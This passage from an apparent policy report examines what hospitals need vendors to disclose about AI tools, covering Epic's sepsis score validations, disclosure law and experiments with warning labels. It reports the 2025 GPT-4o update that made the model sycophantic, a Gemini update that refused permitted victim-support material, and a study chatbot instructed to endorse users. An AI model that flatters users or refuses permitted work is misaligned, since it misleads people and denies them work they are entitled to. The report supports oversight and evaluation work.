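| Identity | Developer and version | Developer and version of the language model, and the company that hosts it |
| Inputs and output | What the score predicts; every input that measures a trait protected by Section 1557 | Which parts of the record reach the model; whether summaries change when only the patient's stated race or sex changes |
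| Training data | Dates, number of hospitals, and patients' age, sex and race | The developer's documentation for vendors, and a description of any data the vendor used for fine-tuning |
| Accuracy | Share of flagged patients who return, and share of returning patients the score misses, at hospitals that supplied no training data | Share of summaries that omit or invent an allergy, drug or diagnosis, in tests on real records |
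| Groups | The same figures by age, sex and race | The same figures for long records and for patients who need an interpreter |
| Local results | Yearly figures for this hospital | A sample of summaries checked by clinicians every three months |
| Changes | 30 days' notice and new test results | 30 days' notice of a new model or new vendor instructions, or immediate notice if the developer gives less |
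| Gaps | A statement of what is missing and why | The same |

The summariser's accuracy clause should specify the size of the test. Suppose clinicians check summaries for 300 patients with a recorded allergy and find that none omits it. If the true omission rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but if it produces 500 summaries a day for patients with allergies, it could still average up to five omissions a day.

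The vendor can test the finished summariser without the language model developer's help, so it has no good excuse for refusing the accuracy clause. But it may be unable to get more information about the training data than the developer already gives its customers. If the hospital has to choose, it should give up detail about the training data and insist on the tests and notice of changes.

The vendor can best get evidence from the readmission score's developer when it renews its licence to sell the score. A hospital that cannot wait until then can ask the vendor to run the score on past patients whose outcomes are known. This would produce figures for the hospital's own population, though a small hospital might have too few patients for reliable results by group.

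The contract should also let the hospital switch off either tool without paying for it if the vendor fails to provide the information or the results fall below an agreed level. The vendor should keep a record of the model and version that produced each output. The hospital should refuse any confidentiality clause that would stop it from sharing test results with other hospitals, since many of them will not have the staff to run their own tests.

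## What does a deployer need to know about a model's behaviour and limits?

A deployer has to make five decisions about an AI tool: whether to buy it, how to set it up, when staff should overrule it, what to monitor and when to switch it off. The disclosure lists in US and EU law mostly start from what a vendor or developer can describe. Starting from the deployer's decisions gives a different list, which for the hospital's sepsis score and note summariser would look roughly like this:

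- To decide whether to buy the tool, the hospital needs to know what it is for, what exactly it predicts or writes, how often it errs in hospitals like this one, and whether it does worse for some groups of patients.
- To set it up, the hospital needs the number of missed cases and false alarms at each possible setting, and the circumstances in which the output is unreliable.
- To know when to overrule it, clinicians need to see what a particular output rests on and how often such outputs are right.
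- To monitor it, the hospital needs an expected error rate, a way to measure the real one, the name and version of the model, and notice when the model changes.
- To decide when to switch it off, the hospital needs to hear what has gone wrong elsewhere and to have a plan for working without the tool.

### A sepsis score that missed two-thirds of cases

Epic Systems makes patient record software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a score for predicting sepsis in this software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the score against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and developed sepsis during 2,552 of them.

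The score raised an alarm in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only 843 of the alarms (about 12%) were for patients with sepsis, so staff had to check about eight patients to find one case. The score also added little to what clinicians had already noticed, identifying just 183 patients with sepsis (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic's information sheet reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured a much lower 0.63. AUC, a common measure for such scores, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

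The difference came largely from the definitions of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to that of federal agencies and ignored scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of little clinical value.

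A hospital reading Epic's sheet wanted to know whether the score would warn staff about sepsis they had not yet noticed. The number on the sheet was defensible, but it mostly measured how well the score agreed with what clinicians had already recognised. To see this, the hospital needed to know how Epic defined a case and which inputs the model used. One input was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, and even HTI-1 would not have required Epic to disclose that input.

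Michigan's result did not hold everywhere either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of Epic's first model produced AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83. With a range that wide, a hospital can infer very little from a single national figure about how accurate the model will be on its own wards.

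Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, addresses several earlier criticisms, and lets each hospital retrain it on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the original at every site. Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right this time, but the paper's source for them is a video call with two Epic employees, which other hospitals cannot look up.

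All four health systems had retrained the model before using it. The study therefore cannot show how well the model works in hospitals that lack the data or staff to retrain it, and it did not measure whether the alarms saved lives. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations used the new version, while more than 100 still used the original.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

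A hospital that buys a sepsis prediction model has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. To catch 60% of cases with the second version of Epic's model, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, Oregon Health & Science University 29, MetroHealth in Cleveland 35, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta 37. If Michigan and Emory had swapped thresholds, Michigan would have missed more cases and Emory would have had more false alarms.

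The AUC also does not show how many alarms are right, because that depends on how common sepsis is. Write p for the share of patients who have sepsis, s for the share of those cases that the tool catches, and f for the share of other patients who trigger a false alarm. Then

share of alarms that are right = s·p ÷ (s·p + f·(1 − p)).

In Oregon, 6.4% of patients had sepsis, and the model raised alarms for 60% of them and for 12% of the other patients. At those rates, about 25% of alarms should have been right, close to the measured 26%. In a hospital where only 2% of patients have sepsis, the same alarm rates would make just 9% of alarms right. MetroHealth had the best AUC of the four, but only 20% of its alarms were right, partly because sepsis was rarer there.

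Nurses need this figure as much as the purchasing committee does. Across the four health systems, between one in eight and one in four patients who triggered an alarm had sepsis. At that rate, an alarm is a good reason to examine a patient, but not enough reason to start treatment before examining them.

Staff also need to know when to ignore a low score. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the sepsis criteria in that first hour without a blood count, compared with 10% at Emory. A doctor who did not know to disregard these early scores could find a low one reassuring.

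Monitoring can mislead a hospital too. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the usual research definition of sepsis relies partly on those orders, so the alarm can help produce the diagnosis that seems to confirm it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, though sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived.

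They would have preferred to test both versions silently, with no alarms reaching staff, but the hospitals depended on the alarms for patient care. A hospital that depends on the alarms cannot safely switch the tool off at short notice unless it has planned another way to look for sepsis.

### When the model changes inside a finished product

Hospitals knew when they replaced Epic's first model with the second. But when a language model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can change it without any action by the vendor or the hospital.

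On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model in its ChatGPT assistant. The update made the model more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this got through testing. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including one that trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released it anyway. By Sunday 27 April the company had recognised the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

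OpenAI had expected the update's effect to be subtle, so it did not announce the update proactively. It later admitted that its release notes had too little detail, and promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models in future and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's account covers ChatGPT but does not mention other companies' products built on its models. Whether those products changed probably depended on which model name the company used. A company could request a dated version, or it could use the name "chatgpt-4o-latest", which gave access to whatever model ChatGPT was using. A month earlier, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) had called that name "risky to build software against" because the model behind it tended to change without warning. Companies that used it presumably received the sycophantic version and lost it within days, while those on a dated version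 probably noticed no change. A hospital using one of these products could not have told from the screen which option its vendor had chosen.

A 2025 update to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro damaged other companies' products. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* reports a complaint from Jack Darcy, an Australian developer whose software helps survivors of sexual violence turn their accounts into structured reports for legal use. Therapists, social workers and government agencies used the software. Google lets developers relax its content filters for work like this, but Darcy found that the updated model refused the material whatever the settings. Some people got stuck partway through intake interviews.

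Other developers complained that Google had replaced their version without notice, so their earlier tests no longer applied. Google confirmed that it knew of Darcy's report, but it had not explained the cause when Techzine published its article.

The account of the Gemini update relies mainly on one developer's report. Refusals are easy to notice, but if a note summariser became slightly more likely to support a doctor's first guess, each summary would still look normal, and the hospital might need months to see a pattern.

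### What language models add to the list

The hospital needs to know the name and version of the language model in its summariser, and whether that version is fixed or follows the developer's latest release. Without these facts, it cannot tell whether news like OpenAI's in April 2025 concerns its product.

Notice of a change is useful mainly because the hospital or vendor can test the new version before relying on it. They could keep a set of old patient records and have both versions summarise them. Suppose the two versions do equally well on most records, but the new one does worse on 12 and better on 2. If neither version were better overall, each of those 14 differences would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of the new version doing worse on at least 12 would be below 1%. A fairly small set of records can therefore reveal a real decline. Each version should summarise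 every record several times, because a language model can respond differently to the same request.

These tests have to cover the finished product, because the developer's tests leave out the vendor's instructions and filters. At OpenAI, changes that had each looked beneficial seem to have caused harm when combined, which also supports testing the whole product.

The hospital also needs an error rate for its own task, and must first decide what counts as an error. A summary for a surgeon may rightly leave out a childhood ear infection, but leaving out a penicillin allergy could kill the patient. Epic and its critics disagreed about how to define sepsis, even though definitions of sepsis are far better established than definitions of a good summary. A figure such as "95% accurate summaries" is almost useless to the hospital unless the vendor explains what it counted as an error.

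Average results also don't show how a model handles unusual inputs. A record may be too long for the model, contain a badly scanned letter in another language, or include a page from another patient's file. It may also contain a sentence that the model treats as an instruction. In each case the hospital needs to know whether the summariser warns the reader or produces a fluent summary anyway.

Finally, the hospital needs to hear about incidents at other sites, because its own tests will probably miss rare failures.

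### Do findings in system cards reach deployers?

Developers often publish findings about a model's behaviour in system cards. Such a finding helps a hospital only if the developer publishes a card that covers the version in use, and the vendor reads it and passes on the relevant parts.

Developers sometimes release models without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its safety report, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international summits. A vendor that wanted to build on the model at that point had no such report to read.

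Cards also tend to cover launches, not later updates. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it describes its safety tests in the system cards for "big new launches". Over the previous year, it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, all focused on personality and helpfulness. A vendor could not have learned from the original launch card how the model behaved in April 2025. A new card for that month's update might not have helped either, because OpenAI had not tested the update for sycophancy.

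Many people who use AI have never heard of system cards. Smith, Chopra and colleagues surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026 for *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026): 250 users of generative AI, 94 builders (technical developers and product teams) and 56 policymakers. Only 29% of users knew of system cards or had used them, compared with 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers. Users who knew of the cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, and builders rated it at 80.

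No group in the survey corresponds to deployers. The closest evidence comes from a scenario in which builders chose a language model for a customer chatbot and picked the three kinds of information they would find most useful. They mostly preferred features that could help with individual answers, led by everyday explanations of the model's answers (55%) and a statement of how confident the model is (48%). Limits on use came fourth, at 38%, up from 15% when the same people had considered a simple factual question. Only 19% chose comparisons with other models, and 12% chose a public document on the model's construction, data, limits and risks.

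Users wanted information on limits more when the stakes were higher. When asking a chatbot where the magnetic north pole is, 12% ranked limits on use among the three things they most wanted to know, compared with 44% when asking about a long headache. This supports warning clinicians about a tool's weaknesses as they use it, as well as describing those weaknesses in a document for the purchasing committee.

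The survey's main result is that 28% of users thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders. The researchers also compared how important people thought each of 13 features was, such as source citations and independent audits, with how many said their AI tool offered it. The largest gap among users was for statements of confidence. These gaps are hard to interpret because the researchers subtracted a percentage from a rating on a five-point scale, and because people may not notice a feature that exists. For example, 121 people could not say whether independent audits were available. The sample was also unrepresentative, since the researchers recruited online and through their own contacts, and about two-thirds of respondents lived in the United States or South Africa.

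A deployer can rely on a model's statement that it is "96% confident" only if somebody has checked that answers with that label are right about 96% of the time on the task in question.

Smith and colleagues conclude that no single transparency standard can serve everyone. Their results only partly support this, because sources and explanations were among the three most popular choices in every scenario. They also warn against using low awareness of system cards as a reason to publish less. A similar point applies to ONC's argument for repealing the source attributes, which relied partly on how rarely clinicians opened them.

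A hospital may get the most use from a system card by treating it as a list of things to test. If the card reports that the model sometimes invents references, the hospital can ask its vendor whether the summariser ever invents a test result. The hospital can use the card this way only if it knows which model the product contains.

### Who at the deployer needs which answers?

An accurate disclosure may still not answer a particular person's question. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) defines a system as transparent to a role, such as recruiter or job applicant, if people in that role can get answers to the questions that their duties and rights give them reason to ask.

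For each role, the paper records what questions people in that role have, what they know about the system's design, and which data from actual cases they can see. They can answer a question only if this information leaves exactly one possible answer. For example, if either a model or a person may have scored an applicant and the recruiter sees only the number, the recruiter cannot know which produced it, however much documentation there is about the model.

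The researchers applied this method to a municipality considering a recruitment tool that interviews applicants by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. After more than ten hours of interviews with the municipality's staff and the vendor, they listed 24 questions for five roles: applicant, recruiter, hiring manager, human resources manager and the person who hears appeals. They then judged how many of these questions people could answer under three ways of using the tool.

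In one arrangement, the tool only collected applications and removed people who lacked mandatory qualifications, and staff assessed everyone else. In another, its scores replaced the first assessments by recruiters and hiring managers, who still met to draw up a shortlist. In the last, its ranking alone determined who got an interview, so nobody looked at the other applicants.

The recruiter asked whether everyone had been treated consistently and without discrimination. That question could be answered fully in the first arrangement, only partly when the tool's scores replaced the first human assessments, and not at all for the applicants the ranking excluded. The product was identical in all three cases, so the vendor's description of it could not have shown this difference.

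The assessment also found that the vendor sent a minority of applicants' answers to outsourced human scorers. The documentation described when this happened, but the results did not show which applicants it affected. The human scorers took earlier answers into account, whereas the model scored each answer separately, so two applicants with the same total might have been scored in quite different ways. The municipality's staff also chose candidates in informal meetings and did not record their reasons. Afterwards the vendor had to disclose which applicants were scored by people, and the municipality introduced new records.

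This is good evidence that the method can find specific, fixable gaps, but one case cannot show how common they are. The municipality had not yet started using the tool. The researchers decided themselves which questions were answerable and did not test whether people would understand the answers. Brännström also co-owns the auditing firm that the municipality paid for the assessment.

### How the three legal lists compare with these needs

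The table compares the deployer's needs with HTI-1's 31 source attributes, the instructions for use under Article 13(3) of the AI Act, and the Annex XII documentation. "Optional" means the vendor could mark the item as unavailable. Article 13 covers only high-risk systems. Annex XII information goes to the platform vendor, so the deployer may not receive it even where the last column has a "yes".

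| What the deployer needs | 31 source attributes | Article 13(3) | Annex XII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and uses to avoid | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the model |
| Definition of what the tool predicts | Partly: the output, but not how the developer identified cases | Not expressly | No |
| Error rates at similar organisations | Optional | Accuracy, but not necessarily at similar organisations | No |
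| Results for different groups | Yes, but optional for outside data | When appropriate | No |
| Missed cases and false alarms at each setting | Not expressly | Not expressly | No |
| Effect of unusual or missing inputs | Partly, through cautioned uses | Yes, for known or foreseeable circumstances | No, only the type, format and maximum size of inputs |
| Basis of an individual output | No | Where applicable | No |
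| Tests of the finished product | Partly: tests on outside data are optional | Yes | No |
| Name and version of the underlying model | No | No | Not in the annex, but in the Code of Practice's form |
| Notice before the model changes | No, only how often the vendor updates the tool | Only changes planned at the first assessment | No |
| Help with monitoring | Yes, but local results are optional | Partly, through maintenance and logs | No |
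| Incidents at other organisations | No | No | No |
| When to stop using the tool, and what to do instead | Partly, through cautioned uses | Partly, through oversight measures | No |

None of the three lists entitles the deployer to the model's name and version, notice of an unplanned change, or reports of incidents elsewhere. Article 20 of the AI Act fills a small part of these gaps, but only for high-risk systems that the provider corrects or withdraws. A hospital using an ordinary note summariser could still learn about a change like the one in April 2025 from the news.

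The lists also do not require error rates at the threshold the deployer will use. A vendor could easily supply these for a sepsis score, because the test data used to calculate the AUC also show how many cases are missed and how many alarms are false at every threshold. A one-page table of these figures would help a hospital more than a more precise AUC.

None of them expressly requires the vendor to disclose the instructions it gives a language model, or to flag individual outputs that came from a person. Such instructions and human involvement can both change what an output means, as the recruitment case showed for hidden human scorers.

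No supplier can fill the last gap, because it concerns the deployer's own procedures. The vendor of a sepsis score does not know which nurse receives an alarm at night or whether that nurse may call a doctor without first checking with a supervisor. The hospital has to record those facts itself, alongside whatever the vendor has supplied.

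## Are disclosures complete, read and useful?

Documents about AI models usually explain how a company built a model and what it is for, but often omit how well the model works elsewhere. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often hospitals open these documents. In experiments, short warnings changed people's opinions of an AI tool more easily than their decisions, but the participants were members of the public rather than hospital staff.

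### What Epic's documents left out

The most detailed check of a vendor's documents predates HTI-1. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) combined 15 published guidelines on describing predictive models into a list of 220 items. Four reviewers then looked for every item in each document that Epic supplied in March 2021 for its 12 most widely adopted models, including its sepsis and readmission scores. A fifth person settled their disagreements.

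The median document contained 39% of the items that applied to it, and the range was narrow, from 31% to 47%. The low percentage matters less than which items were missing, because 77 of the 220 items each appeared in only one guideline, 28 were different measures of performance, and few readers would want a document that covered all 220.

| Item | Documents that included it | Status under HTI-1 |
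|---|---|---|
| How to use the model in patient care | 12 of 12 | Required |
| AUC | 12 of 12 | Only if the vendor chose this measure |
| Make-up of the data, such as patients' age and sex | 6 of 12 | Required for training data |
| Share of true cases the model catches | 5 of 12 | Only if the vendor chose this measure |
| How the vendor updates or locally adjusts the model | 5 of 12 | Update schedule optional |
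| Results for different groups | 4 of 12 | Required for test data from the same source as the training data |
| Tests on outside data | 4 of 12 | Optional |
| Margin of error for the results | None | Not listed |

HTI-1 would have required Epic to add results for different groups to most of these documents, but it would not have required the tests on outside data that eight of the 12 lacked.

The reviewers scored generously, counting an item as present when in doubt. They also gave credit for a plan to test the model in a new setting if the document only told customers to contact a support representative. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% of their judgements, so another team might have reached a somewhat different total.

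After discussing an early version of the study with the researchers, Epic's data science team expanded its documents to include margins of error, its method for handling missing data and more detail on the types of algorithm. No law required these changes, so outside scrutiny can evidently improve a vendor's documents. But copyright prevented the researchers from publishing the passages they had judged, which makes their work hard to check.

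A similar audit of the source attributes would show whether HTI-1 filled these gaps, but nobody appears to have published one. Vendors did not have to make the attributes public, so a researcher would probably have needed a hospital's help to see them. Vendors may start removing the attributes after 28 December.

### What developers of general-purpose models publish

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) did a similar exercise in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* for general-purpose models like the one inside the note summariser. They scored 13 companies out of 100, with one point for each listed item of information that was public about the company and its leading model as of May 2025. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

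The average had been 58 a year earlier, but it is hard to say how much of the fall was real. The researchers had replaced 55 of the 100 items, kept only 9 unchanged, and made several of the others stricter. They had also changed which companies they scored. Still, some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it had used for training but did not in 2025. Only 7 of the 23 companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, compared with 14 companies the year before.

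Of the 100 items, 36 concern what happens after release. Companies averaged about 18 points on these, their best result. They were open about the rules they set for other people, and all 13 published a list of permitted and prohibited uses. They disclosed much less about actual use, averaging 25% on the items about usage data and 29% on those about who uses the model and in which products. To meet one of the latter items, a company must name the five largest outside products that contain its model. A hospital could use that list to identify the model its vendor relies on, but only if the vendor is very large.

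The findings on testing would also concern a platform vendor. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their model's abilities, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorised answers. Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results with the model, and three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. All 13 kept a public log of changes, but at least six did not explain how they number and retire versions.

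The index counts only public information, and a vendor may get more under Article 53 or a contract. Companies earn points for disclosing information, whether or not it is accurate or anyone needs it. Scores also reflect effort, since companies gained almost 10 points on average by corresponding with the researchers after seeing their first results. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the scores describe practice in 2025.

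### Who reads the documents?

ONC said it had no public evidence that anyone had opened a source attribute, and there seem to be no published usage figures. Each hospital decided who had access, so some clinicians may never have been able to open one, and low use could partly reflect those decisions. In late 2024 the agency, then called ASTP, published a leaflet, *DSI Benefits for Clinicians*, urging clinicians to ask their leaders and software vendors to "show me the source attributes!"

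A count of openings could also mislead. Suppose a committee opens the cards for ten tools once each and rejects two of the tools. The software would record only ten openings in a year when clinicians might see thousands of scores. That low count would look like a failure, although the committee used the cards as their supporters intended.

Surveys of American hospitals cover a related question, whether hospitals test their tools. The 2024 survey asked hospitals what share of their predictive tools they had evaluated with data from their own hospital or health system, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*.

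The best-known figures come from a study by Paige Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs*, which used a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, 61% evaluated theirs for accuracy and only 44% evaluated them for bias. Chang and colleagues used the same survey but reported that 80% of hospitals with such models checked accuracy and 73% checked bias. The results probably differ because the studies counted different things. Nong's figures are close to Chang's for hospitals that tested all or most of their models, while Chang's higher figures also include hospitals that tested only a few.

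| Hospitals with predictive AI that reported local evaluation | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy, at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Bias, at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Monitoring after introduction, all or most models | Not asked | 58% |
| Monitoring after introduction, at least a few models | Not asked | 79% |

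Testing therefore became more thorough between 2023 and 2024, mostly because hospitals that already tested some models began testing more of them.

In 2024, 15% of hospitals said they did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy, and only about 3% said nobody had. For bias, 21% did not know. The survey asked for answers from the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested a model, the hospital seems unlikely to make much use of the vendor's documents about it, though someone in a clinical department might.

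Hospitals with more resources are much more likely to have these tools. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Among large hospitals, 96% used it, compared with 59% of small ones. Hospitals with more money were also more likely to test their models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that in Nong's study, local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own tools than at those using tools from their record software vendor.

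Local testing is less common at the hospitals that depend most on what a vendor tells them. The survey results do not show how many of these hospitals read the vendor's document and judged it sufficient, and how many may have read nothing.

Most hospitals with predictive AI have people whose job would include reading such documents. In 2024, 66% of these hospitals had a specific committee or task force accountable for evaluating the AI, and 60% gave department leaders some of that responsibility. These figures don't show whether any of those people read the documents.

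The tools have changed quickly since then. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed survey responses from 2,203 hospitals in 2025 and found that 77% used generative AI, compared with 32% in a 2024 survey. About a third used AI to summarise patients' charts for nurses changing shifts. About two-thirds used predictive AI, which is not necessarily a fall from the 71% reported for 2024, because the newer study counted hospitals that answered "don't know" as non-users and the older one left them out.

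Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had some from their record software vendor and 68% had some from other companies. Among those with generative AI, 61% had some from their record software vendor and 85% had some from other companies. HTI-1 covered other companies' tools only when the record software vendor supplied them, so its disclosure duty would probably have missed many of the newest tools even without the repeal.

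### Do warnings change what people do?

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people who had been through a personal conflict, such as a dispute with someone they knew. Each person discussed the conflict with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

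One group saw no label. A second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI and not human. A third was warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth got the same warning plus a statement that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

The plain AI notice, which resembles the one Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires, had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. But people who join a study about a chatbot probably already know they are talking to software, so the result is weak evidence of how the notice would affect people who would otherwise think they were writing to a nurse.

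Both explicit warnings lowered trust, by at most 0.18 standard deviations, which is a small effect. If trust follows a bell curve, about 57% of people who saw no label trusted the chatbot more than the average person who saw that warning, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. People who saw the warnings also said they were less likely to use the chatbot again. But they felt just as understood and cared for, and the warnings did not detectably change how right they thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends.

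The results do not rule out a small benefit. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about. For either explicit warning, the margin of error includes a reduction of up to about 0.2 in how right people felt, which is above that threshold. For willingness to make amends, the margin of error for the most severe warning rules out a worthwhile benefit.

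For *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults the output of a model that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Some received an introduction without examples, while others saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions. One group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the output. Everyone then rated how much they trusted 15 predictions and estimated how accurate each one was, with a bonus for the best estimates.

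Compared with the introduction that contained no examples, learning about this weakness had small and inconsistent effects on the ratings of individual predictions. It had no clear effect on overall trust in the system once the researchers accounted for differences between people, such as a general tendency to trust AI. People's trust matched the model's accuracy no better after 15 cases than at the start.

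Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they learned in the introduction. Each person saw one of five sets of predictions, and which set they saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far their trust was from the model's measured performance. The introduction explained only about 3% more.

Part of that contrast may be arithmetic. If the model was right 70% of the time in one set and 90% in another, a person who always answered 70% would be exactly right about the first set and 20 points too low for the second, without having noticed any difference. The sets explained 6.4% of the variation in the ratings themselves and the introductions another 5.4%, so the two mattered about equally.

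A label can also persuade patients without helping them choose well, because they may attend to different facts from those a careful buyer needs. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* tested labels for an AI device used in cardiology. It found that patients' trust and willingness to use the device rose most when the label mentioned oversight by a health professional, regulatory approval, high performance and added value. Whether the developer had tested the device on outside data mattered less to patients, though a hospital committee should care a good deal about that test.

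These experiments give reason to doubt that a one-sentence on-screen disclosure will protect people from a model that behaves badly. They are much weaker evidence about model cards, because a purchasing committee has weeks to compare products, can question the vendor and can refuse to buy, whereas the people in these experiments had already started using the tool.

### A complete document can describe a weak tool

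Epic's 2021 document on its sepsis score contained 71% of the relevant items from the Model Facts label, a guideline designed for clinicians. This was close to the average for the 12 documents. Yet the score missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan.

Results from other hospitals also show why a document cannot replace a local test. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined 22 outside studies of Epic's tools, covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. The average AUC was 0.65 for the sepsis score, 0.70 for a readmission score and 0.79 for a general deterioration score. For every tool, at least 93% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance.

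Disclosure is still useful, because a hospital needs the vendor's definitions and figures to design a sensible test. But the number of completed entries is a poor measure of a tool's quality.

### Which study would settle the argument?

A hospital might buy a poor tool despite having a card for it because nobody opened the card or because the card left out the weakness. The committee might also have read about the weakness without understanding it, or had no better product to choose. ONC has no evidence that anyone used the attributes, which is consistent with all of these explanations, and each would call for a different remedy.

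An experiment with real hospital committees could separate them. Researchers would ask every committee to consider the same tool, which would have a known flaw, such as predicting the cost of care when the hospital wants to predict illness. They would assign the committees at random to receive one of three packages:

- the vendor's usual sales material;
- the same material and a complete card that states what the tool predicts;
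- the material, the card and the tool's results on the hospital's own past patients.

The software would record which documents each committee opened, and the researchers would record whether the committee bought the tool, rejected it or asked for changes. If few committees opened the card, ONC would have been right about the readers who matter most. If they opened it but made the same decisions as committees without the card, the problem would lie in the content or in what committees can do with it. If only the local results changed decisions, public money would be better spent helping hospitals test their tools.

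The experiment would be large but feasible. If 20% of committees rejected the tool with the sales material alone and 35% rejected it with the card, the researchers would need about 135 committees in each of the three groups, or roughly 400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nearly 1,600 hospitals with predictive AI answered the 2024 survey, although many belong to the same systems and may share a committee.

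Epic's 12 documents are too few and too alike to show whether tools with more complete documents are more reliable. A separate study could test this by running several vendors' tools on past patient records from the same hospitals and checking whether the tools with fuller documents came closer to their advertised accuracy.

The repeal allows a cheaper but less reliable test. After 28 December, some vendors will probably keep their cards and others will withdraw them, so researchers could compare how the two groups' customers change their choices and local testing over the following years. However, vendors that choose to keep their cards may also make better tools and attract more careful customers, so researchers could mistake these existing differences for effects of the cards.
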